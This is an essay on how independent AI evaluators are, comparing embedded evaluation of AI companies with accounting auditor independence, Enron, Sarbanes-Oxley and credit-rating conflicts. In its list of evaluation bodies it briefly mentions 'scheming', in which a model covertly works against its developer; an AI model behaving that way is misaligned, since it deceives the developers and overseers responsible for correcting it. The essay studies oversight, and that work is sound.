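# The Independence of AI Auditors and Evaluators

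## What makes an auditor independent?

In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, brought in the consulting firm Accenture to test them and check that Anthropic keeps its safety commitments. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the work. People outside both firms will have to decide whether to believe what Accenture tells them.

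Auditor independence is freedom from ties and pressures that could sway the auditor's judgment. It matters for AI companies because outsiders can rarely repeat the audit themselves. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explained that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, since some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Instead, it brings in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and has them report their conclusions. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that there are no standards yet for what these evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic and Accenture nonetheless each expect to put at least $1 billion into this kind of work over five years.

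An audit involves three roles. The audited party makes claims or does things that other people care about. The auditor checks those claims or that conduct against stated criteria. The user of the report relies on the result. For an AI company, the user might be a hospital choosing a model, an insurer, a regulator or a member of the public. The audit exists for the user, who usually has no part in arranging it. For example, no hospital was a party to the agreement between Anthropic and Accenture. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, described evaluators as professionals who audit systems "on behalf of the companies that create them". That is a fair description of who hires them, but if they also served those companies' interests, they would be consultants, and the hospital would have no reason to rely on their report.

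Checks also differ by who performs them. A company that tests its own model performs a first-party check. A customer who tests the model for their own purposes before buying it performs a second-party check. A third party is neither the company nor a user of its product. In *Independent Evaluations* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) judged companies' internal testing more mature than outside testing and noted that insiders have better access to the relevant material. It also warned that companies may be more forgiving of themselves than outsiders would be. *AI Auditing* (Farley and Lansang, 2025) reserves "third-party" for researchers who investigate a company without its knowledge or approval and calls hired outsiders "external", though in ordinary usage both are third parties.

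A third-party auditor may still be chosen and paid by the company it audits, or hope to gain something from that company next year. In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists complained in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests that companies produce or on assessors they select. This is slightly overstated, since government institutes also test models, but companies do select most of the outside assessors now at work.

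### The bodies that check AI companies

- METR is a nonprofit that tests what advanced AI models can do and reviews companies' own reports on risk.
- Apollo Research concentrates on loss of control, above all on "scheming", in which a model covertly works against its developer.
- Transluce is a nonprofit that builds tools for studying how AI systems behave and investigates incidents.
- Goodfire is a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, and OpenAI named it as an embedded assessor in November 2026.
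- SecureBio works on biological risks, including the help that AI models might give to someone making a weapon.
- Faculty is Accenture's specialist AI business and leads the work at Anthropic.
- The UK AI Security Institute, or AISI, is a government body that evaluates advanced models and develops testing methods with its counterparts abroad.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is the American counterpart, within the Department of Commerce.
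- The AI Evaluator Forum is an association of evaluators, twelve of them by the count of a critic, Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*.

Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to its *Governance* page, which dates the Forum's standard, AEF-1, to December 2025. AEF-1 sets minimum operating conditions for independent third-party evaluations and comes with a checklist. The two government institutes have their own network, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026). Its ten members include Britain and the United States, and it considers third-party evaluators crucial to trusted adoption of AI.

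### Audits, evaluations and ratings

These bodies do different jobs. Suppose a company claims that its newest model gives a novice no real help in making a biological weapon. A model evaluator gives the model test questions and scores the answers. The result is a measurement, which may have no pass mark and may not bear on any claim. An auditor starts from the claim and examines what counts as "no real help", whether the tested model and its safeguards match what the company released, and whether the claim holds overall. Someone who compiles a governance rating grades the company rather than the model, often from published documents, and might check whether the company ever set a danger threshold and who inside the company can waive it.

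An audit therefore needs criteria, and AI has few that everyone accepts. Where consensus standards are missing, NTIA considers it critical that auditors disclose the scope and method of their work, since readers otherwise can't compare one audit with another. Beyond test scores, NTIA's list of what an audit should cover includes whether the system performs as claimed and whether it was reviewed internally by someone with real power who had no direct part in building it. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) found in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* that few existing evaluation resources address both how a system is built and deployed and what outcomes it produces. That gap matters to readers of an audit report because a model's good score is little evidence of whether the company would have held the model back after a bad one.

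METR, the best-known evaluator, has said that it did not intend to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight or accountability, and that some people were confused about this. But when it examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, it called the result an "independent assessment", and most readers will rely on that phrase about as much as they would on "audit". Apollo Research has moved closer to auditing. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it proposed that embedded evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' safety claims, and it drew openly on auditing practice in other high-stakes industries. Evaluators need to be independent because readers rely on their findings, so the requirement applies to METR's assessments as much as to Apollo's checks of developers' claims.

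### Independence in fact and in appearance

Accountants have the most developed definitions of auditor independence. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) requires auditors to be independent both in mind and in appearance. Independence of mind, also called independence in fact, means reaching a conclusion free of influences that compromise professional judgement. Independence in appearance means there are no circumstances so significant that a reasonable and informed third party would probably conclude that they had compromised the auditor's integrity, objectivity or scepticism.

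That imagined third party need not be an accountant but has enough knowledge and experience to judge the matter impartially, and weighs all the relevant facts that the auditor knows or could reasonably be expected to know. On this test, a tie counts against the auditor even if only the auditor knows about it, but vague suspicion doesn't.

Readers need an auditor to be independent in fact, but they can inspect only whether the auditor appears independent. One of the evaluators in METR's assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, as Bak-Coleman (2026) pointed out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, with a link to METR's own disclosures. The AEF-1 checklist includes a question about whether evaluation staff simultaneously work for the company or its direct competitors, and the recorded answer, "No", was accurate. Outsiders cannot tell whether the talks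 softened the report, and the evaluator may not be able to either, since bias can be unconscious. IFAC's *Exploring the IESBA Code*, a guide from the accountants' international federation, states that independence of mind is not enough and that an impartial observer must also be able to see it.

An evaluator with no money, friends or job prospects at stake may still be sure, before reading any logs, that the model is dangerous or that it is harmless. IESBA warns accountants about confirmation bias and groupthink for this reason. Farley and Lansang raise a similar worry about researchers who investigate companies uninvited, whose own goals may be narrow. A register of shareholdings would not reveal these biases or goals.

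### Five threats

IESBA sorts the circumstances that could compromise an auditor's judgement into five kinds of threat. Identifying a threat does not mean accusing the auditor of wrongdoing.

- Self-interest: a financial or other interest may sway the judgement. An evaluator negotiates for a job at the AI company while assessing it.
- Self-review: the auditor has to judge work that the auditor, or a colleague, did earlier. A firm helps design a filter against misuse and later tests whether the filter works.
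- Advocacy: the auditor promotes the client's position so far that objectivity suffers. A consultancy that recommends an AI company's models to its own customers also vouches for their safety.
- Familiarity: a long or close relationship makes the auditor too sympathetic. An embedded evaluator spends a year sitting beside the people whose safety tests are under review.
- Intimidation: real or perceived pressure deters the auditor from acting objectively. A company hints that a harsh report will cost the evaluator access to the next model.

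One circumstance can create several threats to independence, and Accenture's relationship with Anthropic is an example. In December 2025, nine months before the evaluation deal, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture, including a dedicated practice built around Claude and training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff. If Faculty found something badly wrong with Claude, the finding would hurt a product that other parts of Accenture are helping businesses adopt. This creates a self-interest threat and quite possibly an advocacy threat.

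Threats to independence can also make an auditor too harsh. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now due to assess OpenAI, Anthropic's rival. Bak-Coleman, who raised the case, noted that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If the stake has any effect, it would probably make Goodfire harder on OpenAI, and undue harshness makes a report inaccurate just as leniency does.

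Under the accountants' code, an auditor who identifies a threat must judge whether the same reasonable and informed third party would consider its level acceptable. If not, the auditor must remove the circumstance creating the threat, apply a safeguard or give up the job. A common safeguard is to have a knowledgeable and impartial person review the work. No safeguard is enough for some threats, so the international standards forbid an auditor to hold a financial interest in an audit client.

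AI evaluation has no single rulebook of this kind, and proposed conditions differ. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. The AI Evaluator Forum set stricter conditions in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It said AI companies should not own or govern the evaluating organisation or have other significant commercial business with it, and no payment should depend on the organisation's findings. Accenture is a very large firm and hardly depends on one AI company, so it arguably meets Anthropic's condition. On a plain reading of the letter, it fails the Forum's condition on other commercial business because of the business group. The Forum's conditions would still let an AI company pay its evaluator a flat fee, which creates its own incentive problems.

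### Competence and access

An auditor can be independent without being competent. A retired judge who has never used a language model might have no ties to Anthropic, but could not tell whether a test for dangerous biological knowledge was any good. IESBA treats professional competence and due care as a duty separate from objectivity. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* also lists evaluators' qualifications and independence separately, and Anthropic lists both expertise and independence among the things evaluators need.

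Independence is also separate from access. Researchers at New York University were studying whether Facebook's ad delivery system had amplified political misinformation. They worked without Facebook's approval, so the company had no say over their conclusions, but it could still cut off their access. In August 2021 it disabled their accounts, saying that their data collection broke its terms of service. Farley and Lansang contrast this episode with one in which the auditors had access and competence but no independence. In 2015 an internal review at Amazon correctly stopped the deployment of a résumé-screening system that discriminated. But Amazon had shown no established standard for discrimination and offered little transparency, so outsiders could not know whether the next review would go as well.

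The two cases suggest why independence and access are hard to have together. AI companies mostly control who gets deep access, and they can attach conditions. In its letter, the Forum therefore asks for as much access as highly privileged employees have, and separately demands protection against retaliation and the freedom to publish. METR had high access for its assessment at Anthropic and could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. Yet METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers had to trust METR's judgment of much of that evidence.

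## Why does payment by the audited party bias an audit?

An auditor who reports a serious problem may lose the client and the fees it would have paid in later years. The accounting researcher Linda DeAngelo built a theory of audit quality on this point in 1981. *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) summarises and criticises her theory. DeAngelo defined audit quality as the market's estimate of the probability that an auditor will both discover a breach in a client's accounting system and report it. An auditor who finds 80% of breaches and reports half of those has a quality of 40%, and the people relying on the audit never learn of the other 60% of breaches.

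An auditor who expects future profit from a client is less likely to report problems. DeAngelo thought this profit came from learning. The first audit of a company is expensive because the auditor has to find out how the business works, and later audits cost less. Auditors competing for a new client therefore bid below cost in the first year, which is known as low-balling, and expect to recover the loss later. If the client leaves early, they don't recover it. Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had shown the learning curve to be significant. But the incentive not to report exists whenever an existing client is worth more to the auditor, for whatever reason, than the next best use of the staff's time.

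### What an honest report costs

Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $2 million a year from a client and expects to keep the client for ten more years. The auditor then finds a breach. Reporting it would certainly end the relationship and, ignoring discounting, cost the auditor $20 million. If the auditor stays silent, it keeps the client, but the breach may come out later, and the auditor would then face a penalty in fines, damages and lost business. Reporting is more profitable only if the chance of exposure times the penalty exceeds $20 million. If the chance is 10%, the penalty must exceed $200 million, which is a hundred times the annual profit.

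The answer depends heavily on how much the client matters:

| Situation | Profit lost by reporting | Penalty must exceed (10% chance of exposure) |
|---|---|---|
| The client is certain to leave | 20 | 200 |
| The client has a 50% chance of leaving | 10 (on average) | 100 |
| The client leaves, but an equally good one replaces it after a year | 2 | 20 |
| The client leaves and also stops buying consulting with a margin of 6 a year | 80 | 800 |

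An auditor who criticizes a client risks being dismissed. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, cite evidence that clients are more likely to change auditors after a critical report. They also note that by 1999 the major accounting firms earned 66% of their revenues and 70% of their profits from services other than auditing. If an audit client also bought consulting, the auditor could stand to lose more profit from the consulting than from the audit.

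An auditor with many clients also loses more if it is caught. Suppose exposure would drive away all the auditor's other clients, each also worth 20. At a 10% chance of exposure, an auditor with more than ten other clients does better by reporting, even if no court or regulator imposes a penalty. DeAngelo treated the profits from other clients as a kind of bond that the auditor forfeits if caught cheating, and concluded that bigger audit firms should be more independent.

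Even in a big firm, the people making decisions may depend heavily on one client. Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, studied the Big Five accounting firms, whose local offices negotiated with clients and issued the audit reports. Each firm's largest client accounted for less than 0.2% of its clients' combined sales, but within a local office the average client accounted for around 8%. Losing a big client could mean staff cuts and lower pay for the office's partners. An Australian auditing standard suggested that no office should regularly take more than 15% of its fees from one client or connected group.

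An evaluator that tests only the most advanced AI models would struggle to meet any such limit, since few companies build them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, points out that an audit firm could more easily limit its dependence by also serving other AI companies or doing work other than auditing. That would help with the sum above, though some kinds of other work create their own conflicts of interest.

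### Opinion shopping

A company can also get a favourable audit without pressuring anyone, by choosing the right auditor, a practice called opinion shopping. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) defines it as "the search for an auditor willing to support a proposed accounting treatment" that suits the company's reporting goals but might make its reports less reliable. The definition appears in *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Compliant Auditors?*, published by the European Corporate Governance Institute.

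Opinion shopping can bias an audit even if every auditor is honest. If five honest auditors each have an independent 30% chance of approving a borderline case, a company that can sound out all five before choosing one has an 83% chance of finding at least one who approves. The published opinion is therefore favourable far more often than a randomly chosen auditor's would be.

Researchers usually can't observe companies shopping for favorable audit opinions, so they infer it. In *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition*, Newton, Persellin and colleagues (2016) estimated each company's chance of a bad opinion if it kept its auditor and if it dismissed the auditor. They counted a company as shopping if it chose the option with the lower chance. Using US data from 2005 to 2011, they found that companies successfully shopped for clean opinions on their internal controls,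 the procedures meant to catch errors in the accounts. This happened mainly where auditors competed hard for business. Among companies that dismissed their auditors, shopping was more likely when the dismissal came late in the year, when management could better predict the auditor's opinion.

The American Accounting Association's *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* (2019) describes a study by Jong-Hag Choi and colleagues of about 3,560 distressed US companies over nine years. They looked at going-concern opinions, in which an auditor expresses substantial doubt that a company can stay in business. They estimated that 57% of the companies shopped for opinions. Of the shoppers, 16% received going-concern opinions, compared with 28% of the others. Among 142 companies that later filed for bankruptcy, 45% of the shoppers had received clean opinions, compared with 19% of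 the non-shoppers.

The 57% may overstate how many executives sought a pliable auditor, because a company can make the convenient choice for other reasons. Newton and colleagues also found no significant shopping for going-concern opinions when they tested for both kinds together. The bankruptcy figures are harder to explain without bias, and so is another finding by Choi and colleagues, that shoppers who switched auditors had more misstatements in their accounts while shoppers who kept their auditor did not. They suggest that a new auditor is easier to pressure because it has start-up costs to recover, much as DeAngelo's theory predicts.

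In Smith School of Business' *Shopping for a pretty picture or an accurate one*, the researcher Hou reports being surprised to find that companies switched auditors more often to get a more accurate audit than to get a softer opinion. Regulators would therefore be wrong to treat every change of auditor as suspicious. Still, when companies choose their own auditors, adding more auditors to the market won't necessarily make audits stricter, and Newton's results suggest it could make them more lenient. The same could happen in AI if more evaluators compete for contracts from the companies they test.

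### Collusion

In 1986 the economist Jean Tirole modelled an organisation with a principal, a supervisor and an agent. The agent does the work and knows whether conditions are favourable. The principal doesn't know, so an agent in favourable conditions can pretend that they are poor, work less and keep the benefit. The principal hires the supervisor to find out. Sometimes the supervisor obtains proof of the true conditions, and sometimes learns nothing. The supervisor can't forge proof, but can hide it and claim to have found nothing.

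When the proof would hurt the agent, the agent will pay the supervisor to hide it. The principal can prevent this by offering the supervisor at least as much to hand over the proof as the agent would pay to hide it. This makes supervision more expensive and less useful to the principal than it would be if the supervisor could be trusted.

In an AI audit, the principal is the public, the agent is the AI company and the supervisor is the evaluator. The proof might be transcripts in which a model gives real help with a weapon. DeAngelo's theory is based on what the auditor would lose by reporting, whereas Tirole's is based on what the company would pay for silence. Suppose a delayed release would cost the company 50, and it offers the evaluator all of that to stay silent. With a 10% chance of exposure, a penalty of 200 is an expected loss of only 20, so the penalty would have to exceed 500 to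 deter the evaluator. Tirole's calculation is the more worrying one, because a major model release is worth far more to an AI company than an evaluation contract is worth to most evaluators.

Tirole assumed that the agent and the supervisor could trust each other to keep a secret bargain that no court would enforce. When the audited company pays the evaluator, the two hardly need such a bargain. The company decides whether to renew the contract, so it can reward the evaluator for keeping quiet about problems without either of them mentioning it, while the public usually pays the evaluator nothing.

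### Honest auditors and motivated judgement

All these calculations assume that the auditor knows about a breach and then decides whether to report it. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues think this is unusual. They argue that most professionals with a conflict of interest don't notice how it affects them, and they call the gradual build-up of pressure "moral seduction". People look for evidence that supports the conclusion they want and pick holes in the evidence against it. In the research that Moore and colleagues review, professional auditors do this too.

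They also suggest how a small lapse could become a large one. In the first year, the auditor lets a borderline practice pass. In the second, the client slightly breaks the rules, and objecting would mean admitting that last year's decision was doubtful. In the third, the auditor accepts a clear violation in the hope that the client will fix it before the next audit. By the fourth, the auditor and client are hiding the violation together. They offered this hypothesis partly to explain how the accounting firm Arthur Andersen came to approve Enron's accounts.

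Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether auditors' conclusions depend on who their client is. They gave 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms five short cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and the other half read that they were working for an outside investor considering investing in the company. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor (p = 0.037, after nine participants withdrew their answers).

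The participants had no fee to lose and no client to face, so eight percentage points is a large effect for one line of text. They were also on their guard, having recently joined from Arthur Andersen after its collapse and signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias". But the result isn't overwhelming. When the auditors gave their own view of the right figures, the difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant. Moore and Tetlock's 2006 paper had also suggested that people go along with someone else's biased proposal more readily than they would make one themselves. If so, auditors who worked out their own answer first should have been less generous to the company, but they weren't.

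In another experiment in the 2010 paper, members of the public advised either the buyer or the seller of a fictional company. Afterwards, each estimated the company's value, knowing that only the experimenters would see the estimate and that they would earn a bonus if it was close to a valuation by a panel of experts. The experts valued the company at $14 million. The sellers' advisers estimated $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' valuation.

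Some advisers got a flat fee, some got a share of their client's gains and some hoped for future business. The form of payment made no significant difference to their private estimates. With only 56 advisers across the three schemes, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, and the advisers had openly taken a side, which an auditor isn't supposed to do. The result is still a reason to doubt that a flat fee makes an evaluator neutral. A flat fee stops the company from paying more for a good result, but the evaluator still works for the company.

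If Moore and colleagues are right, penalties for deliberate fraud leave much of the problem unsolved. An auditor who has sincerely decided that a practice is acceptable sees no breach to report and no penalty to fear. Even a tenfold increase in the penalty would not change that auditor's judgment, though it might persuade the auditor's firm to have someone else check the work. Investigators won't find an incriminating email either, because the auditor never intended anything wrong. Gary Shamis, who chaired a committee of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), told the SEC in 2000: "We would never be influenced by our own personal financial well being." Shamis may well have believed this, but such assurances are weak evidence because a biased auditor can give them sincerely.

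### Do reputation and liability keep auditors honest?

The usual reply is that auditors have a lot to lose from a biased audit, because their opinion is only worth buying if people believe it, and investors can sue over a negligent one. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* says the AICPA accepts that auditors face pressure but maintains that they can still be independent enough for users to rely on them.

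Reynolds and Francis tested whether large fees made auditors lenient. If they did, an office should have been most lenient with its largest clients. Among 2,439 companies with losses or negative cash flow, an office's larger clients were instead more likely to receive going-concern opinions. In a bigger sample, larger clients also had less freedom to adjust their earnings. Reynolds and Francis concluded that auditors were protecting their reputations where a failure would be most visible. But their method assumes that auditors report objectively on smaller clients, so it couldn't detect leniency towards all clients. Francis sent the paper to the SEC while it was considering a ban on consulting for audit clients. He also held a professorship named after KPMG, one of the Big Five, which is the kind of tie the paper examined, though it doesn't make the finding wrong.

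*The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) found that material misstatements in US company accounts seem to have become less common. It estimated the market value lost around the disclosure of such errors at about 0.025% of average annual market value. The chair of the US audit regulator, however, had called a 46% rate of deficiencies in inspected audits "unacceptably high". A deficient audit can still reach the right conclusion, particularly if the company's accounts were already sound. But the misstatement figures leave out undiscovered errors, and they can't show how the same audits would have turned out if someone else had paid.

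The accounting scholar Mark Nelson thought reformers should trust the profession and collect more data before changing the system. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006), in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, replied that doing nothing was the greater risk. How far Nelson's advice applies to AI depends on whether reputation and liability can discipline AI auditors. They can do so only if errors come to light, users can tell good auditors from bad ones, and the auditor stands to lose more from a bad report than the client is worth.

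Some errors in AI evaluation are easier to discover than others. Thousands of people can test an evaluator's claim that a public model refuses dangerous requests within days, but hardly anyone outside the company can check a claim that an unreleased model is under control inside it. A judgement that some disaster is unlikely may also look right for years whether or not it was sound. Financial auditors get more feedback, because companies sometimes go bankrupt after receiving clean opinions they shouldn't have had.

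Users will find it hard to tell evaluators apart. Simunic and Stein argued that people who rely on company accounts judge an audit by the auditor's brand name because they can't see the work. AI specialists may have views on whether METR or Apollo Research does better work, but a hospital choosing a model probably doesn't. Evaluators also have a reputation among their clients, the AI companies, which may prefer an evaluator that is easy to deal with. If users can't tell a strict evaluator from a lenient one, only its reputation among clients brings in business. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for credible oversight of auditors and public registers of their conflicts of interest, which would help users judge evaluators.

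Whether losses exceed fees depends on the evaluator. Accenture has a large business to protect, and a scandal over Claude could damage much of it. But its AI unit, Faculty, is in something like the position of a Big Five local office with one very important client. A small nonprofit might not survive being caught hiding a serious finding, which gives it a strong reason to be candid, but it has less money to pay damages. A hospital can't sue for breach of an evaluation contract it never signed, so it would need some other legal ground. Liability is limited even for financial auditors. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues note that a 1995 US law, passed with generous support from the accounting industry, significantly reduced what accounting firms could owe in securities fraud cases.

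They doubt that distant penalties can outweigh a client's immediate wishes. The firm may care about its reputation over decades, while the individual auditor cares about this year's promotion. So for AI evaluation, reputation looks like a useful check on claims that outsiders can test, but a poor one on claims about what happens inside the companies.

### Access, jobs and prestige

An evaluator that takes no money from an AI company can still lose as much by writing a harsh report as one that does. Suppose continued access to the company's models is worth 1 a year to the evaluator, or 10 over ten years, because it attracts grants and good staff. A one-in-ten chance of a job worth 50 adds 5 on average, and the prestige of being the company's chosen assessor adds another 5. If a harsh report would end all of this, the evaluator loses 20 by being honest. With a 10% chance of exposure, the penalty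 for dishonesty must again exceed 200 to outweigh that loss.

In practice, the organisation gets the access and an employee gets the job, so an evaluation group could have strict rules about its own funding and still send in someone who hopes to work for the company, as METR did at Anthropic. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues consider moves between auditor and client one of the most effective ways to give the two a common identity, so the bias need not come from a conscious hope of being hired. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that the pool of technical experts is small and that many of them hold equity in the leading AI companies.

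Dependence on access is in one respect a worse problem than dependence on money. An evaluator that loses a paying client can look for another, which in the table above lowers the necessary penalty from 200 to 20. But only Anthropic can grant access to an unreleased Claude model, so an evaluator whose work depends on studying that model can't get access from anyone else, however many other clients or donors it has.

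Prestige can also count as a reward for reporting in the sum above, because a researcher who catches a famous company hiding a dangerous result may become famous too. This makes silence less tempting, but it could also tempt the researcher to see a scandal in ambiguous logs.

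## What rules did other industries adopt after auditors failed?

In 2000, the Houston energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other services. The total was well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion, but a much larger share of the income of Andersen's Houston office, where David Duncan, the partner in charge of the audit, worked.

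In February 2001 Andersen's partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. They discussed how much Enron's finance chief, Andrew Fastow, was earning from a partnership that did business with Enron. According to Fox News (2015), they estimated that Enron's fees could reach $100 million a year, concluded that they could manage the risks, and kept the client.

Enron used partnerships to hide losses and debt. Its auditor, Andersen, earned $5.7 million for advice on them and then audited the accounts in which they appeared. CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002) describes an investigation for Enron's board, which concluded that Andersen had failed in its professional responsibilities. Andersen dismissed the investigation as "nothing more than a self-review" that shielded Enron's directors. The complaint was reasonable, but it applied equally to Andersen, which had audited transactions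 it helped design.

Andersen had an internal safeguard, a group of specialists who advised its audit teams on difficult accounting questions. Carl Bass, a member of the group, objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained about him, and in March 2001 Andersen took him off Enron matters.

Enron went bankrupt that December. Its employees lost $2 billion in pension savings, according to the Levin Center's *Congress and the Enron Scandal*. In June 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had given up its licences and 28,000 of its employees had lost their jobs. An audit firm can hardly suffer a bigger penalty, but the risk of it hadn't made Andersen a strict auditor.

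### The Sarbanes-Oxley Act

The auditor stood to lose $25 million a year in audit fees alone, so a ban on the consulting fees that many people blamed would have left much of the pressure in place. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002, also addressed several other pressures.

An accounting firm may not keep an audit client's books, design its financial systems, value its assets, run its internal audit or do several other kinds of work for it. The firm can still sell the client tax advice if the client's audit committee approves. Olshan's *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence* (2003), a law firm's memo, explains that auditors lose their independence if they manage the client, audit their own work or act as the client's advocate. Andersen ran Enron's internal audit for part of the 1990s.

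**Partner rotation.** The lead partner and the reviewing partner must leave the audit after five years and stay away for another five, as Mondaq's *SEC Approves Adoption of Rules Implementing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* explains. Other senior partners must leave after seven. Rotation is meant to stop friendships from softening an audit and to bring in someone who has no past decisions to defend. But the new partner works for the same firm, which still wants the fees and would be embarrassed if its earlier audits were found to be wrong. The European Union requires listed companies to change firms, normally after ten years, though some can extend this. Congress asked its own auditors to study mandatory firm rotation, and they advised against adopting it yet.

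**Cooling-off periods** bar a firm from auditing a company if one of the company's top finance officers worked on that audit for the firm within the previous year. They are meant to stop auditors from going easy on a future employer and former colleagues from influencing the audit from inside the company. A year is short, and the rule wouldn't have affected Richard Causey, Enron's chief accounting officer, who had come from Andersen a decade before the collapse.

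Executives used to choose, in practice, the auditor who checked their figures. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act gives the job of hiring, paying and overseeing the auditor to an audit committee, made up of directors who take no fees from the company beyond their pay as directors. A finance chief who wants a more lenient auditor now has to persuade that committee. The rule works only if the committee does its job well. Enron already had an audit committee, chaired by a retired accounting professor. Exhibits published by the U.S. Senate include presentations from 1999 and 2000 in which Andersen, Enron's auditor, listed high-priority reporting risks for the committee. The committee knew of risks and didn't act on them firmly enough.

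Accounting firms used to review one another, and they had little reason to be severe because they would soon be reviewed themselves. Deloitte reviewed Andersen, Enron's auditor, and gave it a clean report, which Andersen published a month after Enron went bankrupt. Congress therefore created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. It can fine firms or bar them from auditing public companies. Public companies and broker-dealers pay the fees that fund it, so audit firms can't cut off its funding.

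The inspectors need protection from the firms too. KPMG hired former PCAOB staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits the board was about to inspect, which let it revise the paperwork before the inspections. The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019.

### The accounting board in 2026

The PCAOB still exists, but it is weaker than it was two years ago. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill, by 215 votes to 214, that would have closed the board and moved its work to the SEC. The Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the provision didn't belong in that kind of bill, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Elimination of PCAOB can't remain in budget bill, Senate official rules*.

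The SEC appoints the board's five members, approves its budget and can dismiss members at will. Ho (2026), in *SEC Names New PCAOB Chairman and Board Members, Marking Leadership Shift*, reports that the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, pushed out the board's chair, Erica Williams, in July 2025. Her permanent successor is Demetrios Logothetis, a retired partner of the accounting firm EY. The SEC also pressed the board to cut its 2026 budget by 9.4% and the chair's pay by 52%. Ho (2026), in *PCAOB Welcomes New Chair, Board Members Amid Historic Pay Cuts*, expected the new leaders to reflect more of the auditing profession's views.

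Their decisions since then mostly fit that prediction. In June 2026 the board proposed to stop requiring the largest firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August it planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). The board hasn't given up on inspection, though. In November it approved a five-year plan that would overhaul inspections to find poor audits faster, and a $350 million budget for 2027 that still needs the SEC's approval (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). Logothetis spent 40 years at EY and knows how audits go wrong. But if political appointees can dismiss an inspector at any time, it stays independent of the audit firms only as long as those appointees want it to.

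### Credit ratings

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. John Moody began selling ratings to investors in printed manuals in 1909, and other firms followed. In the early 1970s the leading agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead of investors. One likely reason is the photocopier, which let investors copy a friend's manual rather than buy their own.

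Regulators had made credit ratings necessary for issuers. From 1936, US banks could not buy bonds that recognised rating manuals classed as speculative. White (2009), in *Statement of Lawrence J. White*, told the Senate that such rules had given the agencies' judgements "the force of law". In 1975 the SEC began using ratings from agencies it recognised in its capital rules for securities firms. Smith and Wright (2021), in *Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis*, found from the SEC's archives that its officials had argued over whether to endorse agencies paid by issuers before doing so.

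White pointed out that the issuer-pays model ran for three decades without serious trouble. He thought the rating agencies' concern for their reputations and the large number of issuers had kept the conflict of interest in check. A manufacturer that sells a bond every few years has little power to punish an agency for a poor rating. But the mortgage securities of the 2000s came from a small number of banks, each with many deals to place, so an agency that offended one of them could lose a lot of business.

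By the end of 2008, Moody's had given AAA, its top grade, to more than half of the structured securities (bonds built from pools of loans) it had rated. In 2001, only about 6% of investment-grade corporate debt had the top grade. Some of that gap is legitimate, because banks build these securities so that some slices are paid first, which makes them safer. But in 2007 and 2008 Moody's downgraded 36,346 slices, nearly a third of them from AAA (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009, *The Credit Rating Crisis*).

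White argued that the agencies had simply shared a belief that house prices would keep rising. That probably explains a good deal, since many banks lost money on the same securities. It doesn't explain an email from a senior S&P official that Franken (2013) read to the Senate in the speech *Credit Rating Agencies*. The official proposed a meeting about adjusting the rating criteria "because of the ongoing threat of losing deals".

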